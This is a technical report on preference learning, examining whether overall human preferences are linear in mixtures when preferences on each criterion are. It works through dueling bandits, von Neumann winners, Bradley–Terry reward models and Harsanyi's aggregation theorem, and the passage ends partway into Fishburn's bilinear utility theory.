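# Why overall human preferences need not be linear when preferences on each criterion are, and what follows for reward models

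## Comparisons, criteria and mixtures

Preference learning is the study of how to infer what people want from the choices they make. It usually relies on pairwise comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two options, such as two orderings of search results, two driving styles for an autonomous car, or two answers from a chatbot. Researchers collect comparisons because in many applications it is hard or even impossible to put a number on the quality of a single option, as Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) point out in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*.

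A person can compare two options on one criterion, such as comfort or speed, or give an overall preference, a judgment of which is better all things considered. The difference starts to matter when some of the options are random. Suppose a car tosses a coin to decide whether to drive comfortably or fast. A common assumption is that people's opinion of this car is the average of their opinions of the two driving styles. Averaging may be right for comfort alone and for speed alone, but people dispute whether it is right for overall preferences.

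### The preference matrix

People disagree with one another, and the same person may answer differently on another day, so the basic quantity is a probability. Write p(i, j) for the probability that option i wins a comparison against option j. The simplest estimate is the share of comparisons that i has won: if 35 out of 50 people pick i, the estimate is 0.70. A table of all these numbers is a preference matrix. Since one of the two options must win, p(j, i) = 1 − p(i, j), and by convention an option scores 0.50 against itself. (Where people may declare a tie, each option can take half a point.)

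Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, give a real example. They showed 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, simulations of a car under five different policies. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. One policy drove forward as fast as possible, another was programmed to be cautious, and a third kept to the centre lane and moved ahead of other cars when it could. Asked which they would choose to take them to their destination, the respondents produced these overall preferences among the three:

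| Share choosing the row policy over the column policy | Fast | Cautious | Opportunistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Cautious | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Opportunistic | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) uses a different scale. Each entry is the expected result when a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, so an even match is 0. Adding one to an entry and halving the sum gives the probability of a win, so 0.40 on that scale is 0.70 here.

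The same respondents also answered five narrower questions about each pair, and each question yields a preference matrix of its own. For the fast policy against the cautious one, the answers were:

| Question | Share choosing the fast policy |
|---|---|
| Which is less aggressive? | 0.30 |
| Which is more predictable? | 0.30 |
| Which is quicker? | 0.89 |
| Which is more conservative? | 0.32 |
| Which has the lower collision risk? | 0.32 |

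The score vector of the fast policy against the cautious one is (0.30, 0.30, 0.89, 0.32, 0.32), with one probability for each criterion. The overall figure for the same pair was 0.30. The definitions don't specify how to get an overall figure from a score vector, and people may well combine the scores in ways they could not describe.

### Mixtures, and what it is for them to be linear

A mixture is a probability distribution over options, usually written π, where π(i) is the weight on option i. The coin-tossing car is a mixture with weight ½ on each driving style, and any other randomised policy is also a mixture. A language model that samples its answers is one too, because it can give many responses to the same prompt, each with its own probability.

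Preferences are linear in mixtures if the probability that a mixture beats a rival equals the weighted average of its components' probabilities of beating it. When both sides are mixtures, the average runs over both:

p(π₁, π₂) = Σᵢ Σⱼ π₁(i) π₂(j) p(i, j) = π₁ᵀPπ₂

Here P is the preference matrix, and the expression on the right is the same double sum in matrix notation. The sum runs over every pair of options, and each term is the chance that the first mixture produces i, times the chance that the second produces j, times the probability that i beats j. For a car that is fast half the time and opportunistic half the time, compared with the cautious policy, the matrix above gives ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.39 = 0.345. Under linearity, no one needs to watch the mixed car, because the result can be calculated from the table of unmixed policies.

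Linearity is convenient but also a strong restriction, since an average can never exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. Bhatia and colleagues give an invented example in which one policy is tuned for comfort and another for speed, and 60% of people prefer the comfort policy overall. Let R be the equal mixture of the two. Under linearity, R scores ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.55 against the speed policy, but ½ × 0.50 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.45 against the comfort policy, so it loses to the comfort policy. Other mixtures lose to it too. With weight q on the comfort policy, a mixture scores 0.40 + 0.10q against that policy, which is below one half unless q = 1, when the mixture is just the comfort policy. Yet in the example a majority prefers R to each policy, because R does acceptably on both comfort and speed while each of its rivals does badly on one of them. If people ever judge this way,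 their overall preferences are not linear in mixtures.

Much recent work on language models treats the averaging equation as a definition. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the preference for one policy over another as the expected preference between a response sampled from each, and *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does the same separately for every criterion. This quantity is linear whatever people think, because each judgment concerns two particular responses and the averaging comes afterwards. That someone judging the mixture itself would prefer it at the rate the average predicts is a further claim about people, and it could be false.

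### Reward models

Fifty people can compare all ten pairs of five driving policies, but a chatbot has too many possible answers for people to compare every pair. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each response a number, so that the responses people preferred tend to score higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method of that name in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human comparisons and fit the reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that converts its internal representation of a prompt and response into one score.

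A survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, includes a typical comparison of two models' answers to a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a current source because political positions change. The human judge preferred the second answer. The judge may have cared about accuracy, the advice, or the fuller wording, but the data for this pair record only the overall choice.

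To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how the two are related, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If the options have scores r(i) and r(j), then

p(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j))))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 about 0.95. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so, as Liu and colleagues stress, only differences in reward can be learned from comparisons. With five options, the model has four free numbers to account for ten free entries in the preference matrix, so it cannot fit every possible matrix. Lambert reports that most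 preference tuning of language models nevertheless uses it.

### Three meanings of "linear"

This report uses "linear" in three senses. The dispute over mixtures concerns only one of them, and much of the trouble in discussing it comes from confusing that sense with the other two.

*Linearity in mixtures* means linearity in the weight on each option. Doubling the weight on the fast policy doubles its contribution to the mixture's winning probability, regardless of how the probabilities for the unmixed options were obtained.

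A *weighted sum of criteria* combines the separate criteria into one verdict. It uses fixed weights, say w₁ to w₅, that add up to one, and the overall matrix is P(w) = Σⱼ wⱼPʲ, where Pʲ is the matrix for criterion j. Weighted sums are widespread in language-model training, but there they usually combine reward scores instead of probabilities. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the typical approach as a sum of several reward models with non-negative weights that add up to one.

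The driving data illustrate the difference between a weighted sum of criteria and linearity in mixtures. Bhatia and colleagues asked respondents how much each criterion mattered to them, and the average weights, in the order of the table above, were 0.21, 0.19, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.22. Applied to the score vector of the fast policy against the cautious one, these weights predict an overall figure of 0.43, but the respondents' direct answer was 0.30. This is weak evidence against this particular weighted sum, since it comes from one cell of one table and fifty people. It doesn't bear on linearity in mixtures, because neither policy is a mixture. Even if the overall matrix were nothing like a weighted sum of these five criteria, people could still judge every mixture by averaging over that matrix.

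The remaining sense is a *utility linear in an option's features*. A feature here is a number that describes the option, and the utility is the sum of the features, each multiplied by a fitted coefficient. Liu and colleagues write the reward as r(x, y) = ηᵀφ(x, y), where x is the prompt, y the response, φ(x, y) the list of features and η the list of coefficients. The features come from inside a language model, and even a fairly small one, LLaMA 7B, has 4,096 of them. Few correspond to anything a person would recognise as a criterion.

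It is tempting to think that a reward model with a linear final layer must already treat mixtures linearly. For expected reward this is true, and it would be true of any reward function, since the average score of a mixture is the average of its components' scores. Winning probabilities are another matter. Take two responses with scores 4 and 0 and a rival with score 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model they beat the rival with probability 0.95 and 0.27, so linearity in mixtures gives an equal mixture of the two a probability of 0.61. Someone who averages the scores first gets 2, a lead of 1 over the rival, and a probability of 0.73. Both calculations use averages, and the results differ because the logistic curve bends. (The dueling-bandit literature, on learning by repeated comparison, also has a "linear link", which replaces that curve with a straight line: Busa-Fekete and colleagues give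 the winning probability in that case as half of one plus the difference in utilities.)

### The question

Between linearity in mixtures and the weighted sum of criteria there is one genuine connection. Suppose that preferences are linear in mixtures on every criterion, and suppose also that the overall preference is a weighted sum of the criteria with fixed weights. Then the overall preference is linear in mixtures too, since

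Σⱼ wⱼ (π₁ᵀPʲπ₂) = π₁ᵀ(Σⱼ wⱼPʲ)π₂

and the right-hand side is the averaging formula again, applied to the matrix P(w).

Now suppose overall preference is not a weighted sum of the criterion scores. Against some rival, the comfort policy scores 0.9 on comfort and 0.1 on speed, and the speed policy scores 0.1 on comfort and 0.9 on speed. Because preferences on each criterion are linear, an equal mixture of the two policies scores 0.5 on both. People who dislike any option that does very badly on one criterion might choose each unmixed policy over the rival only 30% of the time but choose the mixture 50% of the time. If their overall preferences were linear, they would choose the mixture only 30% of the time too. These numbers are invented, and it would take evidence to show whether real people behave this way, but they are consistent with linearity on each criterion.

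If preferences are linear in mixtures on every criterion, must the overall preference be linear too? If so, a table of overall verdicts on unmixed options is enough to evaluate every mixture, and one can use it to find what Dudík and colleagues call a von Neumann winner, a mixture that beats or ties every option. If not, evaluating mixtures from that table can give wrong results. One would have to ask people about mixtures directly, or keep the criteria separate and choose a mixture by its score vectors, as Bhatia and colleagues do with their Blackwell winner.

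## The case for linear overall preferences: dueling bandits and the von Neumann winner

The main case for linear overall preferences comes from research on how a program can find the best of several options by trial and error. The classic version of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler plays one of several machines at a time, sees what it pays, and tries to find the best one without losing too much on the others. When the only evidence is people's preferences, the program has no payout to observe.

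*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2012) replaced the payout with a comparison. A program, called the learner, has K options. In each round it picks two of them for a duel and observes only which one wins. The preference matrix stays the same from round to round. The paper's main example is a search engine newly installed on a company's intranet. The engine has K ways of ranking documents and has to find out which one suits the company's staff. It can merge two rankings into one page of results and record which ranking's documents people click.

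Each of these experiments is also a page of results for someone who wanted to find a document, so bad choices have a cost. Yue and colleagues call the accumulated cost *regret*. If b* is the best option, then a duel between i and j adds

(p(b*, i) − ½) + (p(b*, j) − ½)

to the strong regret, and only the smaller of the two terms to the weak regret. Among the three driving policies of the previous section, the cautious one is best, since it beats the fast policy with probability 0.70 and the opportunistic policy with probability 0.61. A duel between the fast and opportunistic policies therefore costs 0.20 + 0.11 = 0.31 in strong regret and 0.11 in weak regret. A duel between the cautious policy and itself costs nothing, though it also teaches the learner nothing.

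To show that a learner can keep its regret low, Yue and colleagues assume that the options have a total order, in which the better of two options always has more than an even chance of winning. They also assume *strong stochastic transitivity*, which says that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A's lead over C (its probability of winning minus one half) is at least as large as the larger of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. Their third assumption, the *stochastic triangle inequality*, limits A's lead over C to the sum of those two leads. So if A beats B with probability 0.60 and B beats C with probability 0.70, A must beat C with a probability between 0.70 and 0.80. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies all three assumptions when no two scores are equal.

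Their learner picks a candidate, compares it in turn with all the remaining options, and discards those it clearly beats. If an option clearly beats the candidate, it becomes the new candidate. The expected regret over T rounds is at most proportional to (K log T)/ε, where ε is the best option's lead over the runner-up, and no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The learner doesn't need mixtures, because when the options have a total order, it only has to find the one option that beats all the others.

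### Condorcet, Borda and Copeland winners

An option that beats every other option is a *Condorcet winner*. Later algorithms drop the total order and assume only that such an option exists. But there may be no such option, even when every user's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of users rank three options in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

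Dudík and colleagues studied how often web search lacks a Condorcet winner. They took 136 rankers (programs that put search results in order) from a Microsoft dataset and simulated the clicks of a user who wants general information on a broad topic. In random subsets of the rankers, the chance that one ranker beat all the others fell rapidly as the subsets grew. Because the clicks were simulated, this is better evidence of the effect of set size than of how often real preferences lack a Condorcet winner. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) cites another search dataset, MSLR-WEB10k, as having no Condorcet winner.

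The following invented example has no Condorcet winner either, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A:

| Probability that the row option beats the column option | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

One solution is to choose the *Borda winner*, the option with the best chance of beating an opponent drawn at random from the list. At least one always exists. Here C averages 0.60 against the other two, while A and B average 0.45 each, so C is the Borda winner. But the averages depend on which other options are in the list. Adding two exact copies of B lowers C's average to 0.50, because C tends to lose to B, and raises A's to 0.575. A becomes the Borda winner, although nobody's opinions have changed.

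The *Copeland winner* is the option that beats the largest number of others. In the example each option has one win, so all three are Copeland winners. Adding a single copy of B breaks the tie, because A then has two outright wins and every other option has one. Dudík and colleagues regard this sensitivity to copies as a serious defect, because a large set of policies may contain many that behave identically. They also give a matrix of five options in which one option is both the Copeland winner and the Borda winner. It beats three of its rivals but loses to the fourth 75% of the time.

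Akash and colleagues note, however, that the Borda winner can reflect people's preferences better than the Condorcet winner does, and that it is more robust to estimation errors. Suppose X beats both Y and Z with probability 0.51, while Y beats Z with probability 0.90. X is the Condorcet winner, but it barely beats either alternative. Its Borda score is only 0.51, while Y's is 0.695. Someone who cares about margins of victory could reasonably choose Y.

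### A mixture that no option beats

Dudík and colleagues proposed to let the winner be a mixture. A *von Neumann winner* is a mixture w such that

Σᵢ w(i) p(i, j) ≥ ½ for every option j

If preferences are linear in mixtures, the left-hand side is the probability that w beats j, so w beats or ties everything in the list.

Every preference matrix has such a mixture. To see why, think of the matrix as a game between two players who each choose a mixture, w for one and u for the other. The player with w wins with probability p(w, u) = wᵀPu. Let V be the highest winning probability that this player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does:

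V = max_w min_u p(w, u)

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 establishes that in a game of this kind it makes no difference who has to commit first:

max_w min_u p(w, u) = min_u max_w p(w, u)

Now use the fact that one of the two must win, so that p(w, u) = 1 − p(u, w). The right-hand side becomes

min_u max_w (1 − p(u, w)) = 1 − max_u min_w p(u, w) = 1 − V

The last step holds because both players choose from the same set of mixtures, so renaming the variables doesn't change the value. So V = 1 − V, and V = ½. Some mixture wins at least half the time against every option and every mixture of options.

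In the cycle, write a, b and c for the weights on A, B and C, and look for a mixture that exactly ties each option. Only the leads over one half matter:

- Against A: −0.2b + 0.3c = 0
- Against B: 0.2a − 0.1c = 0
- Against C: −0.3a + 0.1b = 0

The equations give c = 2a and b = 3a. The weights must add up to one, so the mixture is (1/6, 1/2, 1/3). It scores 0.50 against A, since (1/6) × 0.50 + (1/2) × 0.30 + (1/3) × 0.80 = 0.50. The same sum with the other two columns gives 0.50 against B and C.

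B gets half the weight, even though it does no better than A on the Borda count and worse than C, because each option's weight is proportional to the winner's lead in the contest between the other two. C beats A by a wide margin, so C would easily beat a mixture without much B. The weight on A is small because B's lead over C is small.

Clones cause no problem for the von Neumann winner. If the list contains three copies of B, the half of the weight that went to B can be split among them in any way without changing how the mixture behaves. When there is a Condorcet winner, the only von Neumann winner puts all its weight on that option. So the von Neumann winner is the cautious policy in the driving example and X in the example of X, Y and Z. Anyone who thought Y the better choice has the same objection to the von Neumann winner as to the Condorcet winner.

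As a fact about tables of numbers, the existence of w doesn't depend on how people judge mixtures. Linearity comes in when one concludes that people who judged w as a whole would choose it over each rival at least half the time. (Existence would even survive a weaker assumption. More general minimax theorems require only that p(w, u) be continuous and concave in w, which allows people to like a mixture better than the average of its components. In that case, though, nobody could work out the winner from the table of unmixed options.)

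### Why no mixture can beat all its components

Under linearity any mixture π is an even match for itself. The formula for the probability is

πᵀPπ = Σᵢ Σⱼ π(i) π(j) p(i, j)

Swapping the names i and j leaves the sum unchanged, and p(j, i) = 1 − p(i, j), so

πᵀPπ = Σᵢ Σⱼ π(i) π(j) (1 − p(i, j)) = 1 − πᵀPπ

and therefore πᵀPπ = ½.

This becomes more interesting when one groups the same sum by opponent:

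Σⱼ π(j) p(π, j) = ½

Here p(π, j) is the probability that the mixture beats its own component j. By the equation, the average of these probabilities, weighted by the mixture's own weights, is one half. If the mixture beats one component, it has to lose to another. For example, under linearity, the previous section's equal mixture R of a comfort policy and a speed policy scored 0.55 against the speed policy and 0.45 against the comfort policy.

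So we can test linearity by asking people to compare a mixture with each of its components. If a majority prefers the mixture to every component, or every component to the mixture, their overall preferences are not linear in mixtures. We don't need to know the preference matrix, because linearity implies that the mixture's win rates against its components, weighted by their shares of the mixture, average one half whatever the matrix is. But people must judge the mixture itself, not single draws from it.

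Preferences can pass this test and still fail to be linear. In another of the previous section's examples, people chose a mixture over an outside rival 50% of the time when averaging predicted 30%, and comparisons between the mixture and its components might not reveal this gap. A mixture also differs from a compromise. A car that always drives at a moderate speed may beat both a very fast car and a very slow one. This is compatible with linearity because the moderate car is a third option with its own row in the matrix.

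### Policies as options, and two learners that play each other

A search engine shouldn't use the same ranking for every query. In the contextual version of the problem, the learner receives some information x before each duel, such as a description of the user, and the preference matrix can depend on x. The goal is now to find a good policy π, which picks an option π(x) for every x.

Dudík and colleagues handle this case by treating whole policies as the options. The probability that policy π beats policy ρ is the probability that π(x) beats ρ(x), averaged over the contexts that come up. This gives another preference matrix, with a row and a column for each policy. The minimax argument applies to it unchanged, so there is always a mixture of policies that beats or ties every policy in the set. However, the matrix is enormous. Even three rankings and ten types of user give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies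 and about 3.5 billion entries.

Regret needs a new definition as well, since there may be no best policy to compare with. Dudík and colleagues look at the options a_t and b_t that the learner actually chose in each round t, and ask how well the most successful fixed policy would have done against them. In terms of probabilities, the regret is

max_π Σ_t [p_t(π(x_t), a_t) + p_t(π(x_t), b_t) − 1]

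If this grows more slowly than the number of rounds, then in the long run no policy in the set would win noticeably more than half its duels against the learner's choices. Under the assumptions of Yue and colleagues, the definition matches theirs up to constant factors.

In *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014) suggested learning to play this game well by running two ordinary bandit algorithms against each other, a method they called Sparring. One algorithm chooses the left option and the other chooses the right. Each counts a win as a payout and otherwise works as it would on slot machines. Sparring clearly did best in their experiments, but they could only conjecture a bound on its regret. A bound is hard to prove because each algorithm's payouts depend on the other's choices, and the other keeps changing how it chooses.

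Dudík and colleagues got round this difficulty by using two copies of Exp4.P, a bandit algorithm with guarantees that hold even if an adversary sets the rewards. In each round, both copies see the context and each picks an option. One copy receives the outcome of the duel, +1 or −1, as its reward, and the other receives the opposite number. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T rounds is at most a constant times √(KT ln(N/δ)), where N is the number of policies. Because of the logarithm, this bound grows slowly with the number of policies. For example, ln 59,049 is only about 11.

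This bound counts duels between single options, so it would hold even if people judged mixtures in some non-linear way. To stop learning after m rounds and deploy a winner, Dudík and colleagues average the distributions over policies that one copy used in those rounds. The result is close to a von Neumann winner, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. But this guarantee relies on linearity, because it assumes that the averaged mixture wins as often as the separate distributions do on average.

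### What the rest of the literature assumes

Most research on dueling bandits is not about mixtures. The survey by Busa-Fekete and colleagues tabulates twelve algorithms that rely on some structural property of the preference matrix, and each looks for a single option or a ranking of options. Six assume a Condorcet winner, five assume a total order or some form of transitivity, and one assumes that a few strong options stand out from many weak ones.

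Some of this work relaxes the original assumptions only a little. *Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) allows violations of strong transitivity and reports real click data on six retrieval functions. Its method still assumes a total order, and its bound on regret grows with γ⁷, where γ measures how far the preferences depart from strong transitivity. A γ of 2 therefore multiplies the bound by 128.

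Recent papers on general preference matrices also tend to concern single options. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) distinguishes results on strong regret, which is zero only when both options in a duel are the Condorcet winner, from results on weak regret, which is zero when at least one is. *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (2025) combines duels with numerical payouts and assumes only that both kinds of feedback rank the options in the same order, so the best option is again a Condorcet winner.

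Akash and colleagues allow the preference matrix to change from round to round and let the learner show m options at once. They assume that the user chooses each displayed option with probability proportional to the sum of its pairwise probabilities of beating the others on display. If all three options of the cycle were displayed, A and B would each be chosen with probability 0.30 and C with probability 0.40. This averaging assumption differs from linearity in mixtures because it concerns how people choose from a menu where every item is certain. It could be false even if people judged all mixtures linearly.

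Another large group of papers assumes that each option has a hidden utility, and that the probability of one option beating another depends on the difference between their utilities. Ailon and colleagues use the linear link, which makes this probability a linear function of the difference. Averaging the utilities of a mixture then gives the same result as averaging its winning probabilities, so averaging utilities produces preferences that are linear in mixtures. The logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model doesn't have this property, as the previous section showed.

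In *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2022) allow almost any smooth curve in place of the straight line. Their options are points in a continuous space, and they look for the point that minimizes an unknown convex function. They remark that this is very different from looking for a von Neumann winner.

Every model with a fixed utility for each option rules out the cycle. If A has a higher utility than B, and B than C, then C can't have a higher utility than A. The option with the highest utility beats all the others and is the von Neumann winner, and the learner needs no mixtures to find it.

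In the contextual papers, "linear" usually refers to the utility. Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, describe each option by a list of d features, x for one option and y for the other, and set

p(x, y) = μ((x − y)ᵀθ)

where θ is an unknown list of coefficients and μ is an increasing curve such as the logistic. Their regret is the gap between the highest utility available and the average utility of the two options in the duel. It grows at worst in proportion to d√T, apart from logarithmic factors, and much more slowly when the outcomes of duels are nearly certain.

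*Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) says that work on contextual dueling bandits typically assumes a utility linear in the context vectors. But *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) argues that linear utilities can't capture the complicated ones found in real problems. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) covers duels with a non-linear utility h, where x beats y with probability μ(h(x) − h(y)). *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) allows a general utility function and treats the linear one as a special case.

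All these changes concern how features determine utility, not whether people judge a mixture by averaging. A related problem is that the logistic curve flattens out when the difference in utility is large. A lead of 5 in utility gives a winning probability of 0.993 and a lead of 6 gives 0.998, so duels between very unequal options reveal little about the size of the gap. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) is about this problem, which is also separate from the question of averaging.

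The table sorts the main examples:

| Work | What it assumes about preferences | What it looks for | Needs linearity in mixtures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dudík and colleagues | Any preference matrix | Von Neumann winner | Yes, for judgments of the mixture as a whole |
| *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* | Any preference matrix | A regularised von Neumann winner, for language models | Yes, in the same way |
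| Yue and colleagues | Total order, strong transitivity, triangle inequality | Best single option | No |
| Akash and colleagues | A Condorcet winner, or any matrix if the aim is a Borda winner | Condorcet or Borda winner | No |
| *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* | Duels and payouts agree on the order | Condorcet winner | No |
| Ailon and colleagues | Hidden utilities, straight-line link | Option with the highest utility | No |
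| *Neural Logistic Bandits* | Non-linear utility | Option with the highest utility | No |
| Di and colleagues | Utility linear in features | Option with the highest utility | No |

A "no" in the last column means that the result about single options holds no matter how people judge mixtures. Linearity still affects how the result can be used. If linearity holds and there is a Condorcet winner, no mixture beats that option, so a learner loses nothing by ignoring mixtures. Without linearity, people might prefer some mixture to the best single option, as they do in the comfort-and-speed example, and none of these learners would try it.

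### What linearity makes possible

The best argument for linear overall preferences is that they are useful with few other assumptions. Utility models rule out cycles, but a population's preferences can form a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. The von Neumann winner always exists, without assuming transitivity or hidden utilities.

Linearity also greatly reduces the data needed, because the table of preferences between unmixed options is enough to evaluate every mixture. For 136 search rankers, that table covers 9,180 pairs, however many mixtures are of interest.

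In the search data, the von Neumann winner was a mixture of only a few rankers. Dudík and colleagues sampled over a million preference matrices, and no winner put weight on more than five rankers. The great majority used one or three. In over 99.9% of cases the mixture included at least one Copeland winner, so in practice the two approaches mostly favour the same rankers.

A more serious obstacle is that the two copies of Exp4.P need time and memory proportional to the number of policies. Dudík and colleagues therefore give two further algorithms that never list the policies. Both start by duelling random pairs of options and recording the results. They then search for the winning mixture using an ordinary classification program, which takes the loss of each option in each recorded context and returns the policy with the lowest total loss. The number of duels needed grows only logarithmically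 with the number of policies.

These algorithms depend on linearity throughout. They represent each policy by its choices in the recorded contexts and each mixture by the weighted average of those records, then calculate the mixture's score from that average. They also learn more slowly, with regret growing as T^(2/3) instead of √T. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, before constants and other factors.

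Linear preferences would be convenient, which is a reason to hope that people have them but not evidence that they do. The search experiments don't provide that evidence, because the simulated users responded to particular pairs of rankings and never judged a randomised search engine as a whole. Defending linearity therefore requires either a principled reason why overall preferences should average, such as a set of axioms, or data from people who have compared mixtures with their components.

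## The case from axioms: when the overall preference must be a weighted sum

The best-known axiomatic argument about overall preferences comes from welfare economics. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) asked how a society should rank risky policies, given what each of its members wants. His aggregation theorem shows that, under conditions that look mild, society must rank them by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem also applies when the members are replaced by criteria, such as comfort and speed, that one person combines into an overall preference.

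Economists call a mixture a *lottery*. A utility gives each lottery a number, and it is linear if a lottery's number is the weighted average of the numbers of the options in it. With criteria in the place of persons, the theorem assumes that:

- each criterion has a linear utility, so that a lottery's comfort score is the average comfort score of its options;
- the overall preference has a linear utility U;
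- two lotteries with equal expected scores on every criterion are equally good overall.

It follows that U is a weighted sum of the criterion utilities u₁ to u_k, plus a constant:

U = a₁u₁ + … + a_ku_k + b

Since the theorem assumes that the overall utility is linear, it can't show that people's overall preferences are linear. It shows what else they must accept if they are. (It also concerns utilities instead of winning probabilities, though under the linear link described earlier it makes no difference which of them one averages.)

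### The proof

The proof is short when there are finitely many options. A lottery p gives option i the weight p(i), and linearity means that U(p) = Σᵢ p(i)U(i). Let d(1) to d(n) be any numbers that add up to zero and satisfy Σᵢ d(i)uⱼ(i) = 0 for every criterion j, where n is the number of options. Adding a small enough multiple of d to the lottery that weights all options equally gives another lottery, because the weights still add up to one and none of them is negative.

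The two lotteries have the same expected score on every criterion, so by the last assumption they are equally good overall, and Σᵢ d(i)U(i) = 0. We can treat U, each uⱼ and a list of n ones as vectors. Any d that is perpendicular to all the uⱼ and to the list of ones is also perpendicular to U. By a standard fact of linear algebra, U must then be a linear combination of the uⱼ and the list of ones. This is the formula above, with the list of ones supplying the constant b.

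### What the weights can be

So far the weights may be zero or negative. For example, someone who likes comfort and dislikes speed, with the utility U = u₁ − u₂, still treats lotteries with equal scores on each criterion as equally good. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, gives further conditions that restrict the weights. If a lottery that is at least as good on every criterion is always at least as good overall, no weight is negative. If such a lottery is also strictly better overall whenever it is strictly better on some criterion, all the weights are positive. Dividing U by the sum of the weights then makes them add up to one.

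The weights are unique, apart from a common scale, only if each criterion has two lotteries that differ on that criterion alone. If the scores for "less aggressive" and "more conservative" driving always agreed, neither criterion would have such a pair, and any split of their combined weight would give the same U.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that the weights might depend on the utilities being combined. For criteria, this means comfort could count double in one set of cars and half in another. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answered him with a version in which a single rule must handle every possible set of utilities, and the ranking of two lotteries depends only on their scores. If there are at least three options, the same weights must then apply in every case.

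### A choice among three properties

Suppose a chatbot's answer scores 1 or 0 for accuracy and 1 or 0 for readability. Lottery X gives, at even odds, an answer that is both accurate and readable (1, 1) or one that is neither (0, 0). Lottery Y gives, at even odds, an answer that is accurate but unreadable (1, 0) or one that is readable but wrong (0, 1). Both lotteries have an expected score of ½ on each criterion.

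A reader who finds an answer useless if it fails in either respect might multiply the two scores. The product is 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for the other three outcomes, so on average X is worth ½ and Y is worth 0. This reader's utility is linear in lotteries, yet they prefer X to Y even though both have the same expected scores.

In general, one can't have all three of the following: a linear overall utility, respect for expected scores on each criterion (lotteries with the same expected scores are equally good), and a way of combining criteria that isn't a weighted sum. Any two are possible:

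| How to value a lottery | X | Y | What one gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two expected scores | ½ | ½ | A combination other than a weighted sum |
| Take the expected product of the scores | ½ | 0 | Respect for expected scores |
| Multiply the two expected scores | ¼ | ¼ | A linear overall utility |

Multiplying the expected scores isn't linear because Y is worth ¼, although it is a mixture of two outcomes that are each worth 0.

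So rejecting weighted sums doesn't commit anyone to non-linear overall preferences. The reader who takes the expected product rejects weighted sums, but has linear preferences on each criterion and overall. To get non-linear overall preferences, we must also assume that people judge a mixture by its expected score on each criterion, as the comfort-and-speed example in the first section does. Whether people average before or after they combine the criteria is an empirical question that the axioms don't settle.

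One could keep the weighted sum by adding "accurate and readable" to the list of criteria. X scores ½ on the new criterion and Y scores 0, so their scores are no longer equal on every criterion. But any overall utility can be made a weighted sum this way, since it could itself be added as a criterion. The theorem therefore restricts the overall preference only if the list of criteria is fixed in advance.

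*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) shows that the theorem still holds approximately when people respect expected scores only approximately. If a lottery at least as good as another on every criterion is never worse overall by more than ε, then U differs from some weighted sum (plus a constant) by at most ε/2. For the product utility, the worst case is the gap of ½ between X and Y, so ε is ½ and the bound is ¼. The weighted sum ½u₁ + ½u₂ − ¼ meets this bound, with an error of exactly ¼ on each of the four outcomes. That is a large error on a scale from 0 to 1, so a weighted sum is a poor substitute when criteria are useful only together.

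### Preferences without a single utility

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that a single utility describes the overall preference, which rules out cycles. The dueling-bandit literature, however, wants linearity for any preference matrix, including cyclic ones. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn introduced a suitable theory in 1982. Instead of giving each lottery a number, he gave one to each pair of lotteries, φ(p, q), which is positive when p is preferred to q. It is *skew-symmetric*, meaning that φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p), and *bilinear*, meaning that

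φ(p, q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i) q(j) φ(i, j)

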